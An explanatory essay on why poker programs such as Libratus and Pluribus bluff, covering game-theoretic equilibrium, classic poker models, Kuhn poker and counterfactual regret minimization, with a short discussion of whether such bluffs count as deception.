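# Bluffing by superhuman poker systems, and whether it is deception

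## Poker, hidden cards and the dispute about bluffing

A bluff in poker is a bet or raise with a weak hand, which wins only if the opponent folds. Since 2017 computer programs have beaten professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, with strategies that include bluffs. The programs' designers supplied the rules of the game and a method for finding strategies that win chips, and this method produced the bluffs without anyone programming them in. Whether such a bluff is deception depends partly on how poker works and partly on what "deception" means.

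### A hand of Texas hold'em

A hand begins with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, which put money in the pot. The dealer gives each player two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then puts three shared cards face up on the table, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting each time. On their turn, players can check (pass without betting, if nobody has bet yet), bet, call a bet by matching it, raise it, or fold, which means giving up the hand and any money they have put in the pot. In the no-limit game, players can bet up to their whole stack of chips. If all but one player fold, the remaining player takes the pot without having to show any cards. If two or more players remain after the last round, they turn over their cards in a showdown, and the player who can make the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones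 wins.

A player can win a pot without the best hand by getting everyone else to fold. A value bet is a bet with a strong hand, which gains when a weaker hand calls. A value bet and a bluff of the same size look identical to the opponent, and an opponent who folds usually never learns which it was.

Poker players call the two-player game "heads-up". Most people play with more at the table, often six, but researchers worked on heads-up first. Brown and Sandholm (2017), the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientists who built the program Libratus, give a practical reason for this. A two-player match has a clear winner, because nobody can collude and a bad player cannot make a mediocre third player look good.

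### Why hidden cards make poker unlike chess

In chess, both players see the whole board. Someone who takes over a game halfway through can look for the best move from the position alone, and that move is equally good whether or not the opponent predicts it.

Suppose a poker player holds the best possible hand and bets. The bet earns something extra only if an opponent calls, and the opponent's decision depends on what else the player might be betting with. If the player bets only with the best hand, opponents who have noticed will fold every time. Brown and Sandholm use this example in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, their 2019 paper on the six-player program Pluribus, to explain why a program has to work out what it would do with every possible hand before it acts on the one it holds. Bluffing all the time fails too, because opponents will then call. Their earlier paper on Libratus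 states the general point: "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played".

A player's range is the set of hands the player could hold at a given point, each with its probability. To an onlooker, all 1,326 two-card combinations are equally likely before the betting starts, and each action then changes the probabilities. Suppose a player always raises with a pair of aces and raises one time in four with a seven and a two of different suits, a notoriously bad hand. There are 6 ways to hold the aces and 12 ways to hold the seven-two. Leaving all other hands aside, when this player raises, they have aces twice as often as seven-two (6 against 12 × ¼ = 3). If they raised with seven-two every time, they would have seven-two twice as often as aces when they raised. Opponents should then call far more readily, which would make the same raise with aces worth more.

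*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) explains that a poker player's correct decision depends on what the opponent's past actions reveal about the opponent's cards, and that what those actions reveal depends on what the opponent has inferred about the player's cards. A program therefore cannot settle one betting decision without some account of the rest of the strategy.

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

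In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do with every possible hand in every possible situation. A pure strategy always takes the same action in the same situation. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, for instance calling seven times in ten and folding the other three. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Darren Elias, a professional who played against Pluribus, said the program's major strength was its ability to use mixed strategies. He said human players try to do the same, but most cannot randomise consistently.

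Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player might randomise. It is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who notices and switches to paper, but someone who picks each option with probability one third cannot lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the probabilities. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property, one for each player, is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

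The equilibrium probabilities depend on the stakes. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Rock's double win over scissors (2 × 20%) then offsets its single loss to paper (40%), and the other two options balance in the same way. If a player chose scissors more often, the opponent could gain by playing rock.

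A strategy's exploitability is the amount it loses, compared with equilibrium play, to an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly. In the ordinary version of rock-paper-scissors, with one point at stake, always choosing rock has an exploitability of one point a round. Choosing rock half the time and the other two a quarter each reduces this to a quarter of a point. Poker programs used to be very exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues report a test in which four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including top entries from 2016, could each lose more than three big blinds a hand. That is four times what a player would lose by folding every hand.

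In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose each move at random a third of the time, that player cannot win on average either, because every opposing strategy does equally well. In poker, the equilibrium player can win on average because an opponent can make many mistakes that lose money.

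With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each work out a different one will probably end up unevenly spaced. For Pluribus, their six-player program, Brown and Sandholm gave up equilibrium as the goal and aimed to beat strong humans in practice. An argument about bluffing that relies on the properties of equilibrium therefore applies better to Libratus, which plays heads-up, than to Pluribus.

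### The early theory of bluffing

The mathematics of bluffing is much older than the programs. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (Guazzini and Vilone, 2009) reports that the mathematician John von Neumann was working on poker as early as 1926. In 1928 he published what is now called the minimax theorem. It holds that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value v, such that one player has a mixed strategy that wins at least v on average against any opponent, and the other has one that never loses more than v on average. Either player could publish the probabilities in their strategy in advance and keep this guarantee, as long as their cards and the outcome of each random choice stayed private.

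The French mathematician Émile Borel, in a 1938 book, and von Neumann, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, written with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, each solved a simplified form of poker. *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, compares the two. In both, each player pays one unit into the pot and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player may bet a fixed amount, and the second may then call or fold. The models differ when the first player does not bet. In Borel's model that player forfeits the pot, while in von Neumann's the player checks and the hands go straight to a showdown, as they can in real poker.

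When the bet equals the pot, von Neumann's solution has the first player bet with every hand above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with the hands in between. The second player calls with hands above 5/9. The bets with hands below 1/9 are bluffs, since they lose whenever the second player calls. The first player bluffs with the worst hands rather than middling ones because a middling hand has a fair chance of winning a showdown if it checks, while a very weak hand gives up almost nothing by betting. In Borel's model, every hand that does not bet loses anyway, so the first player does best to bluff with the better of the losing hands. In both models, one bet in three is a bluff at this bet size.

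Von Neumann's bluffer always bets a hand of 0.05 rather than randomising, and the second player stays uncertain only because the cards are hidden. Norman argues in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this lack of randomising depends on allowing only one bet size. With many sizes, the original equilibrium no longer exists, and in the solution Norman proposes instead, the player bluffs at random with low hands.

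Von Neumann and Morgenstern also gave two motives for bluffing, which Guazzini and Vilone quote. The first is to seem strong when weak, which works at once if an opponent folds a better hand. The second is to seem weak when strong, which helps in other hands, because an opponent who has seen a player bet with nothing will be more willing to call when that player bets with a strong hand. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote of giving a "(false) impression" in both cases, and von Neumann elsewhere described real life as consisting of bluffing and "little tactics of deception".

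Von Neumann's theorem concerns payoffs and probabilities, and does not refer to the impressions players form of each other. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the American mathematician Harold Kuhn noted that people generally took bluffing to be a psychological matter that put poker out of reach of mathematics, but that the game plainly fell within von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. He thought the amount of computation prevented a complete analysis.

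### The programs

That obstacle lasted more than sixty years. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, and a team of professionals still beat the program Claudico by a wide margin in 2015. Four later programs matter most for the question of bluffing.

| Program | Published | Developers | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | March 2017 | University of Alberta, with Charles University and the Czech Technical University | Heads-up no-limit hold'em |
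| Libratus | December 2017 | Carnegie Mellon University | Heads-up no-limit hold'em |
| Pluribus | July 2019 | Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI | Six-player no-limit hold'em |
| ReBeL | 2020 | Facebook AI Research | Heads-up no-limit hold'em and the bluffing game Liar's Dice |

DeepStack's paper came out before Libratus's, but which system succeeded first is disputed. DeepStack beat professional players, but in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, a press release from the university that built Libratus, Spice (2017) objected that DeepStack had not yet faced the top ones. Libratus had beaten four leading heads-up specialists in January 2017, eleven months before its paper came out.

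### Is a program's bluff deception?

One survey of deception by AI systems includes Pluribus's bluffs among its examples. Noam Brown, who built the program with Sandholm, treats bluffing as mathematics. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, he explained that players bluff to be unpredictable, because opponents will fold to anyone who bets only with good hands.

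A bluff could be both the solution to an equation and a deception. In the ordinary sense, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to believe something false, and each part of that definition is hard to apply to a poker program.

One question is whether a bluff leaves anyone with a false belief. An opponent who folds the better hand loses money by it. But a well-informed opponent concludes only that the bettor is probably strong and sometimes bluffs, and that may be exactly right.

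Another question is whether the bluffer intends to deceive. A human bluffer usually hopes to mislead the other player. A program that has settled on its betting frequencies because they win chips may have nothing like that hope, although its bluffs still succeed only when somebody folds.

The definition does not mention rules, but the rules of poker may affect whether a bluff is deception. All the players have agreed to a game in which a bet is not a promise about the bettor's cards. That agreement might mean that a bluff deceives nobody, or only that the players have allowed each other to deceive.

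## Why the best strategy includes bluffs

A game with a single bet is enough to show the mathematical reason good players bluff. The pot holds 1 chip. One player, the bettor, receives a strong hand or a weak hand with equal chance, and only she sees which. The strong hand always beats her opponent's hand, and the weak hand always loses to it. She can check, and the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet 1 chip. If she bets, her opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1 chip, and then the better hand takes all 3 chips. Both players know these rules and odds.

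In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson solve a general version of this game, which they call Basic Endgame. It approximates some situations in the last betting round of real poker, when one player has either completed a winning hand or missed it and the other cannot tell which.

### Solving the one-bet game

The chip in the pot no longer belongs to either player, so the figures below include only what each player wins or loses from this point on.

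With a strong hand the bettor should always bet, because checking wins the 1 chip in the pot, while betting wins 1 chip if the opponent folds and 2 if he calls. With a weak hand, checking wins nothing, and a bluff wins 1 chip if the opponent folds and loses 1 if he calls.

Suppose she never bluffs. An opponent who learns this will fold to every bet, so she wins the pot with her strong hands and nothing with her weak ones, averaging 0.5 chips a hand. But if he always folds, she would do better to bluff with every weak hand. He would then learn to call every time, so she would win 2 chips with each strong hand and lose 1 with each weak hand, again averaging 0.5. She would then do better to stop bluffing, and he would do better to go back to folding. No pair of pure strategies is stable, so the equilibrium has to be mixed.

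A player has a reason to mix two actions only if both do equally well on average. Each player's equilibrium frequencies must therefore leave the other player indifferent between the actions they mix, and this condition is enough to find the frequencies.

Let c be the probability that the opponent calls. A bluff wins 1 chip with probability 1 − c and loses 1 chip with probability c, for an average of 1 − 2c. Checking a weak hand wins 0. Bluffing and checking are equal when c = 1/2, so the opponent calls half the time. If he called less often, the bettor would gain by bluffing with every weak hand, and if he called more often, the bettor would gain by never bluffing.

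Let q be the proportion of her bets that are bluffs. When he calls a bluff, he wins the pot and her bet, which total 2 chips. When he calls a strong hand, he loses 1 chip. Calling therefore wins him 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, on average, and folding wins him 0. The two are equal when q = 1/3. She bets all her strong hands, and weak hands are equally common, so she must bet half of her weak hands to make one bet in three a bluff. In four typical hands, for example, she bets two strong hands and one weak hand.

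In this equilibrium, she wins an average of 1.5 chips with a strong hand, because he folds half the time and calls half the time. She averages zero chips with a weak hand. Her average over all hands is 0.75 chips, which is 0.25 more than she wins by never bluffing or by always bluffing, once her opponent has adjusted.

### Where the gain comes from

In equilibrium, the bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, because half of them win a chip and half lose one. She would do just as well by checking every weak hand, as long as her opponent kept calling half of her bets. The whole gain comes from her strong hands. If she never bluffed, he would never call, and a strong hand would win only the pot. Her bluffs make it reasonable for him to call, and his calls raise her average with a strong hand from 1 chip to 1.5.

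Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that a player may bluff either to seem strong with a weak hand or to seem weak with a strong one. Here, the first motive gains nothing on average, and all of the bettor's extra winnings come from the second.

The cost of not bluffing is also delayed. If the bettor gave up bluffing, she would still average 0.75 until her opponent noticed and stopped calling, so someone who looked at a single hand would find no reason to bluff.

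### Publishing the strategy

The table shows the bettor's average winnings for three ways of playing her weak hands and five calling frequencies. She always bets her strong hands.

| Weak hands she bets | He never calls | He calls 40% | He calls 50% | He calls 60% | He always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

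When she bets half of her weak hands, her average is 0.75 whatever her opponent does. She could therefore tell him before the game that she will bet every strong hand and toss a coin to decide whether to bet each weak one. If he always folded, her strong hands would win only the pot, but so would every bluff. If he always called instead, her strong hands would win more and her bluffs would lose, and these two changes cancel exactly.

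As in von Neumann's theorem, she only has to keep her cards and the result of each coin toss private. Her opponent can know everything else about her method, including how often she bluffs.

The other two rows show what happens when a player announces a different strategy. If she announced that she never bluffs, he would always fold, and if she announced that she always bluffs, he would always call. She would average 0.5 in either case. Both strategies have an exploitability of 0.25 chips a hand, and a player who uses either relies on the opponent not finding out.

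### Bluffing against an opponent who folds too often

She can sometimes win more than the equilibrium strategy's steady 0.75. Suppose the opponent folds 60% of the time and calls 40%. Each bluff then wins 0.2 chips on average (0.6 − 0.4), so she should bluff with every weak hand, which raises her overall average to 0.80. Even if he folded only 51% of the time, each bluff would earn 0.02 chips on average, and betting every weak hand would still be best. If he calls more than half the time, bluffs lose money on average and she should never bluff.

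In poker theory, a player therefore has two reasons to bluff. In an equilibrium bluff, she bets a weak hand at the frequency that an equilibrium strategy prescribes, whoever the opponent is. In an exploitative bluff, she bets a weak hand because she expects this particular opponent to fold too often. The opponent sees the same bet in both cases. She can work out the equilibrium frequency from the rules alone, but to bluff exploitatively she has to predict his behaviour, and her prediction may be wrong.

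An exploitative bluffer also takes a risk. If she bluffs with every weak hand and the opponent switches to calling every bet, her average drops from 0.80 to 0.50. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, point out that a sophisticated opponent can deceive and then exploit a player who tries to exploit others. For example, the opponent might fold on purpose in several small pots to encourage bluffing, then call in a large one. Ganzfried et al. add that exploitation is especially hard in very large games, where a player sees the opponent act in only a small fraction of the possible situations.

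### Other bets and other odds

The same reasoning works for any pot P and any bet B. A call loses B if the bettor is strong and wins P + B if she is bluffing. If a proportion q of her bets are bluffs, the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding when q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, so q should be B/(P + 2B). A bluff wins P if he folds and loses B if he calls. If he calls with probability c, the bettor is indifferent about bluffing when (1 − c)P = cB, so c should be P/(P + B).

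| Bet size | Bluffs as a share of all bets | How often the opponent calls | Bettor's average share of the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 | 67% |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 | 75% |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 | 83% |
| Ten times the pot | 10/21 | 1/11 | 95% |

The figures in the last column apply when strong and weak hands are equally likely. A larger bet gives the opponent worse odds, since he must risk more to win the same pot. He therefore calls less often, and the bettor can bluff more often. As the bet grows, the proportion of bets that are bluffs approaches one half but never reaches it.

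The bettor's average payoff also rises with the size of the bet. Ferguson and Ferguson report an unpublished 1976 result by Cutler, who let the bettor choose any size up to a maximum. The bettor may as well always bet the maximum, and whenever the equilibrium is mixed, betting less is a mistake. Using one size for strong hands and another for bluffs is also dangerous, because the opponent may be able to tell them apart.

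The chance of a strong hand affects how many weak hands the bettor should bet, but not q or c. If she is strong with probability s, she should bluff with a fraction s/(1 − s) × B/(P + B) of her weak hands. Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) gives the case where s is 1/4 and the bet equals the pot. She should then bluff with one weak hand in six, which again makes one bet in three a bluff.

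Ferguson and Ferguson give an example from five-card stud, a form of poker in which most cards are face up. One player shows the 5, 6, 7 and 8 in mixed suits, and the opponent shows a pair of kings. The first player wins only if their one hidden card is a 4 or a 9, which would complete a straight. An onlooker would count 44 unseen cards, of which 8 win and 36 lose. If the earlier betting and the opponent's own hidden card made no difference, the first player should make a pot-sized bet with all 8 winning cards and with 4 of the 36 losing ones. The player could decide beforehand to bluff whenever the hidden card is a queen, so that the random deal determines when they bluff. Real players would rarely agree on the odds so precisely, and Ferguson and Ferguson note that nervousness or hesitation can also give a hand away.

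If the bettor has a strong hand at least two times in three, she can make a pot-sized bet with every hand and bluffs will still make up no more than a third of her bets. The opponent should then always fold. The bettor wins the whole pot every time, so each bluff earns money even against perfect play.

A second round of betting allows more bluffs in the first. Ferguson and Ferguson solve a version in which the bettor can make a pot-sized bet, and another if the opponent calls. When fewer than four in nine hands are strong, five out of nine first-round bets are bluffs. The bettor bets again with two fifths of the bluffs that the opponent calls, so one in three second-round bets is a bluff, as in the game with one round.

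He still calls only half of her first-round bets, even though most of them are bluffs, because a call may only lead to another bet. If the first pot is 1 chip, he wins 2 chips when she gives up, which happens after a third of his calls. After the other two thirds she bets again, and he loses 1 chip on average whether he calls or folds, so his first-round calls break even overall.

### Kuhn poker

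Kuhn poker, a simplified game that Kuhn introduced in 1950, lets either player bet, unlike the one-bet game, and can be used to check the formulas. Each player puts an ante of 1 chip in the pot before the deal, then receives one card from a pack of three: a jack, a queen and a king. The first player may check or bet 1 chip. After a check, the second player may also check or bet. A player who faces a bet may call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

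Kuhn counted 27 pure strategies for the first player and 64 for the second, then reduced them by discarding obvious mistakes such as calling with a jack or folding a king. The first player has a family of equilibrium strategies. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on learning to exploit weak play in poker, describes them with a single number α, from 0 to 1/3.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
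| First player bets at the start | α | never | 3α |
| First player calls after checking | never | 1/3 + α | always |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | never | always |
| Second player calls a bet | never | 1/3 | always |

The pot holds 2 chips when someone bets 1, so the formulas predict that a quarter of all bets are bluffs and that players call two thirds of the bluffs. After a check, the second player bets every king and one jack in three, so one bet in four is a bluff. The first player bets three kings for every jack, which gives the same proportion. When the first player bluffs with a jack, the opponent is equally likely to hold a queen or a king, and calls with a third of the queens and all of the kings, which is two thirds of the time. The second player's bluffs are also called two thirds of the time, whatever the value of α.

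Against the second player's equilibrium strategy, the first player loses an average of 1 chip with a jack and 1/3 of a chip with a queen, and wins an average of 7/6 chips with a king, including the ante. Each card comes up a third of the time, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thought this disadvantage plausibly came from having to act first.

The first player can avoid bluffing altogether. When α is 0, the first player checks every card at the start, so a check reveals nothing about the card, and there are no opening bets that need bluffs to get called. The first player can still win an extra chip with the king, because the second player sometimes bluffs after a check and the first player calls. Checking the king and betting it both win 7/6 of a chip on average, so the first player can do either.

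The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, and it requires bluffing with a jack one time in three. If both players check when the second player has a king, the second player wins only the ante. The second player can win more only by betting and getting called, but the first player would never call with a queen if the second player never bluffed. Folding every queen to a bet would raise the first player's average result with a queen from −1/3 of a chip to 0, and the first player would win at least 1/18 of a chip a hand overall instead of losing 1/18.

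Checking with a strong hand in the hope that someone else will bet is called slow-playing, or trapping. Kuhn called it "underbidding". In his game, the more often the first player slow-plays, the less often it should bluff. At α = 0 the first player slow-plays every king and never bluffs, and at α = 1/3 it bets every king and bluffs with a third of the jacks. For values in between, it does some of each. Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, describes bluffing and slow-playing in Kuhn poker as elements of "deceptive behavior". He also computed equilibria for versions with more cards and checked them numerically for packs of up to 500.

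Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. When the bet is smaller than the ante, both players must bluff. When it is larger than the ante but less than twice the ante, only the second player must bluff, and the first never does. When it is at least twice the ante, neither player bluffs and the game is even. A player who bluffs with a jack faces a king half the time, and a king always calls. With a bet that large, the bluffer loses at least as much to kings as he could win from queens. In the one-bet game the opponent never holds a certain winner, so a larger bet always allows more bluffs. Hidden cards alone do not guarantee that the best strategy includes bluffs, because the opponent must also fold often enough for a bluff to break even.

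### Three players

Ganzfried and colleagues explain why a player should bluff in three-player Kuhn poker, which adds an ace to the usual jack, queen and king. If a player bets only with aces and some kings, an opponent who holds the other of those two cards knows which one the bettor has. Only an opponent with the ace will then call, so betting a king can't win a chip from a worse hand. It is better to bet aces and sometimes jacks, which makes the decision hard for opponents with queens and kings. The player should also check some aces, because otherwise a check would show weakness and encourage the others to bet.

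The game also shows how the two-player guarantee breaks down. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a large family of equilibria for this game. In all of them, the first player starts by checking and the second player loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand. The second player can choose how often to bluff with the two lowest cards, up to a quarter of the time. These bluffs do not change the second player's average result, but they can move as much as 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third.

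As in the Lemonade Stand Game, players can also do worse by following different equilibria. In an example from Szafron and colleagues, the second player loses 1/32 of a chip a hand instead of 1/48 when the second player's strategy comes from one equilibrium and the third player's from another. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

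Even the amount each player should expect to win can be unclear. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, Nash and Shapley studied the first three-player model, which has two kinds of hands and one bet size. The game has a definite value for each player when the ante is no larger than the bet or more than four times the bet, but they found at least two cases in between where it has no definite value.

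An equilibrium strategy can still do well in practice. Ganzfried and colleagues entered one against ten programs from a class project, built with methods ranging from hand-written rules to neural networks. Each group of three programs played matches of 3,000 hands in every seating order, with the same cards dealt to each seat. The equilibrium program won the most chips overall. Because the opponents all came from one class and the game is very small, this result does not show that equilibrium play would beat strong players in a larger game. They also tested two versions of the program, one in which the second player never bluffs with either of the two lowest cards and one in which the second player bluffs with each of them a quarter of the time. The two versions won almost exactly the same amount.

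## How self-play training arrives at bluffs

A few lines of algebra solve the one-bet game, but hold'em is far too large for that. Programs approach its equilibrium through self-play, that is, by playing against copies of themselves. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), every competitive hold'em program of at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with some version of CFR.

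### Regret matching

Regret here measures how much more a player would have won with a different action if everyone else had acted as they did. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses the dollar. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regret is 1 for paper, 2 for scissors and 0 for rock.

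Regret matching turns these numbers into the next strategy. The player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, so here it chooses paper one time in three, scissors two times in three and rock never. If the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock, the total for rock rises by 1 and the total for paper by 2. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. An action whose total is zero or negative is never chosen, unless no action has a positive total, in which case all actions are equally likely.

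### Extending it to a game with hidden cards

CFR handles hidden cards and several decisions in a hand by running regret matching separately in every information set, a group of situations that look the same to the player who has to act. The one-bet game has three information sets: the bettor with a strong hand, the bettor with a weak hand, and the opponent facing a bet. The third contains two situations because the opponent cannot tell which hand the bettor has. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets.

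CFR starts with every action equally likely and then repeats the following steps.

1. For each information set I and each action a, it computes v(I, a), the average amount the player would win by choosing a there and then following the current strategy. If I contains several situations, CFR weights each by how likely the deal and the opponent's current strategy make it.
2. It computes v(I), the average amount the current mixture of actions wins from I.
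3. It adds p(I) × [v(I, a) − v(I)] to the total regret R(I, a). Here p(I) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions would lead to I if the player did everything possible to get there.
4. It sets the next probability of a to R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b), where R⁺ is the total regret with negative values replaced by zero and the sum covers all the actions b available at I.

The word "counterfactual" refers to the assumption in step 3 that the player tries to reach I. Without this assumption, a player who stopped using a line of play would learn nothing more about it and might never return to it.

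CFR also keeps a running average of the strategies from all rounds. It weights each round's probabilities at I by the chance that the player's own earlier actions would have led there. In the one-bet game no player acts twice, so these weights are all 1 and the result is an ordinary average.

### The first rounds of the one-bet game

Let b be the probability that the bettor bets a weak hand, s the probability that she bets a strong one, and c the probability that the opponent calls. As before, a bluff wins 1 − 2c chips on average and a check with a weak hand wins nothing. Each round therefore adds (1 − b)(1 − 2c) to the regret for bluffing and −b(1 − 2c) to the regret for checking. For the opponent, each round adds (1 − c)(2b − s) to the regret for calling and −c(2b − s) to the regret for folding. The table omits a factor of 1/2 for the deal from all four amounts because it does not affect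 the proportions.

| Round | Weak hands she bets | Bets he calls | Regret for bluffing | Regret for checking | Regret for calling | Regret for folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
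| 6 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | −2.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 67% | 0% | 1.33 | −0.17 | −2.17 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 1.33 | −1.17 | −1.17 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 1.33 | −2.17 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 1.33 | −3.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 100% | 45% | 1.33 | −3.26 | 1.38 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 100% | 72% | 1.33 | −2.82 | 1.66 | −0.17 |

The regrets are totals at the end of each round, and they determine the percentages in the next row. In round 1 everyone acts at random, so half of all bets are bluffs and calling is profitable. Betting a strong hand does better than checking it, so from round 2 on she bets every strong hand.

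In round 2 he calls every bet, and each of her bluffs loses a chip. By round 3 she has stopped bluffing, which makes his calls a mistake, and by round 5 he folds every time. Bluffing would now win the pot whenever she has a weak hand, so its regret climbs from −1.50 to 1.00, and in round 7 she starts bluffing again. She now bets every weak hand, which makes calling profitable again, so he resumes calling in round 11. He calls every bet from round 13 to round 22, and by round 20 she has again stopped bluffing.

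Her strategy in round 2 happens to be the equilibrium one, but she abandons it at once because he is calling too often.

The swings continue, and each takes longer than the last. In round 100 she bets every weak hand and he calls every bet, and each of these strategies has an exploitability of 0.25 chips a hand. But over the first 100 rounds, she has bet 53% of her weak hands on average and he has called 45% of her bets. Her average strategy has an exploitability of less than 0.02 chips a hand, and his has an exploitability of less than 0.03. Both rates approach 50% as the rounds go on.

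### Why the average approaches equilibrium

Zinkevich and colleagues rely on a known theorem about two-player zero-sum games. If both players' average regret over a run is less than ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone.

To prove this, suppose the first player won w per round on average. Low regret means that no fixed strategy would have won the first player more than w + ε per round. A fixed strategy wins the same on average against the opponent's changing strategies as it would against their average, so no strategy wins the first player more than w + ε against the opponent's average strategy. The same argument applied to the opponent shows that the first player's average strategy wins at least w − ε whatever the opponent does. These two limits are 2ε apart, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by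 switching away from their average strategy.

What remained was to keep regret low across a whole game. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets in the separate information sets, and that regret matching drives each of those towards zero. After T rounds, player i's average regret is at most

Δᵢ × |Iᵢ| × √|Aᵢ| / √T,

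where Δᵢ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, |Iᵢ| is the number of the player's information sets, and |Aᵢ| is the largest number of actions available at any of them. Four times as many rounds halve the limit.

The bettor in the one-bet game has two information sets with two actions each, and her payoffs range from −1 to 2. With these values, the formula guarantees an average regret of no more than 0.01 chips after 720,000 rounds. This guarantee is very loose, though. After 100 rounds, it shows only that her average regret is below 0.85 chips, while the actual figure in the run above is about 0.02.

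The theorem does not guarantee anything about the strategy in the latest round, and Neller and Lanctot call the belief that it does the most common misunderstanding about CFR. Cai, Farina and colleagues (*Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, 2023) tested a popular variant that resets negative regrets to zero after each round. In a game with three actions per player and a single equilibrium, the latest strategies were still clearly out of equilibrium after 100,000 rounds. The gains each player could have made by changing strategy added up to roughly 0.1, where payoffs ranged from −4 to 3.

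Some newer variants do settle. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, prove that the latest strategies of one such algorithm approach a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game written as a table of payoffs. This would save a program from storing a second copy of its strategy for the average. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, prove a similar result for two variants in which the players update in turn. They also give a game in which one of these variants settles when the players update in turn but not when they update simultaneously.

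### More than two players

The proof works only for two players. With two opponents, what a fixed strategy would have won depends on which strategies those opponents used together in each round. Averaging each opponent's strategies separately loses that information, so low regret no longer guarantees an equilibrium.

Some weaker guarantees still hold. Brown and Sandholm note that in any finite game, a CFR player's average result over the whole run comes to match that of the best single strategy in hindsight. CFR also eliminates actions that are always worse than some alternative, and then any that become always worse once those are gone. Neither guarantee determines how often a player should bluff, so researchers have to test the frequencies that six-player training produces in actual play.

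### Sampling instead of searching everything

The basic algorithm visits every situation in the game in every round, which is impossible in hold'em. Monte Carlo versions of CFR visit a random sample of situations and use it to estimate the regrets. The estimates are noisy, but each round takes so much less computation that the program can run far more rounds.

In their experiments, Zinkevich and colleagues sampled only the cards. They worked on heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, and simplified it by grouping similar hands. The simplified game still had 1.65 trillion states, but after sampling the cards for a round, the program had to visit only 18,496 of them. It ran 2 billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand within the simplified game, compared with 750 thousandths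 for a player who always folds. After a tenth of those rounds, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, and the maximum loss was already below 13 thousandths.

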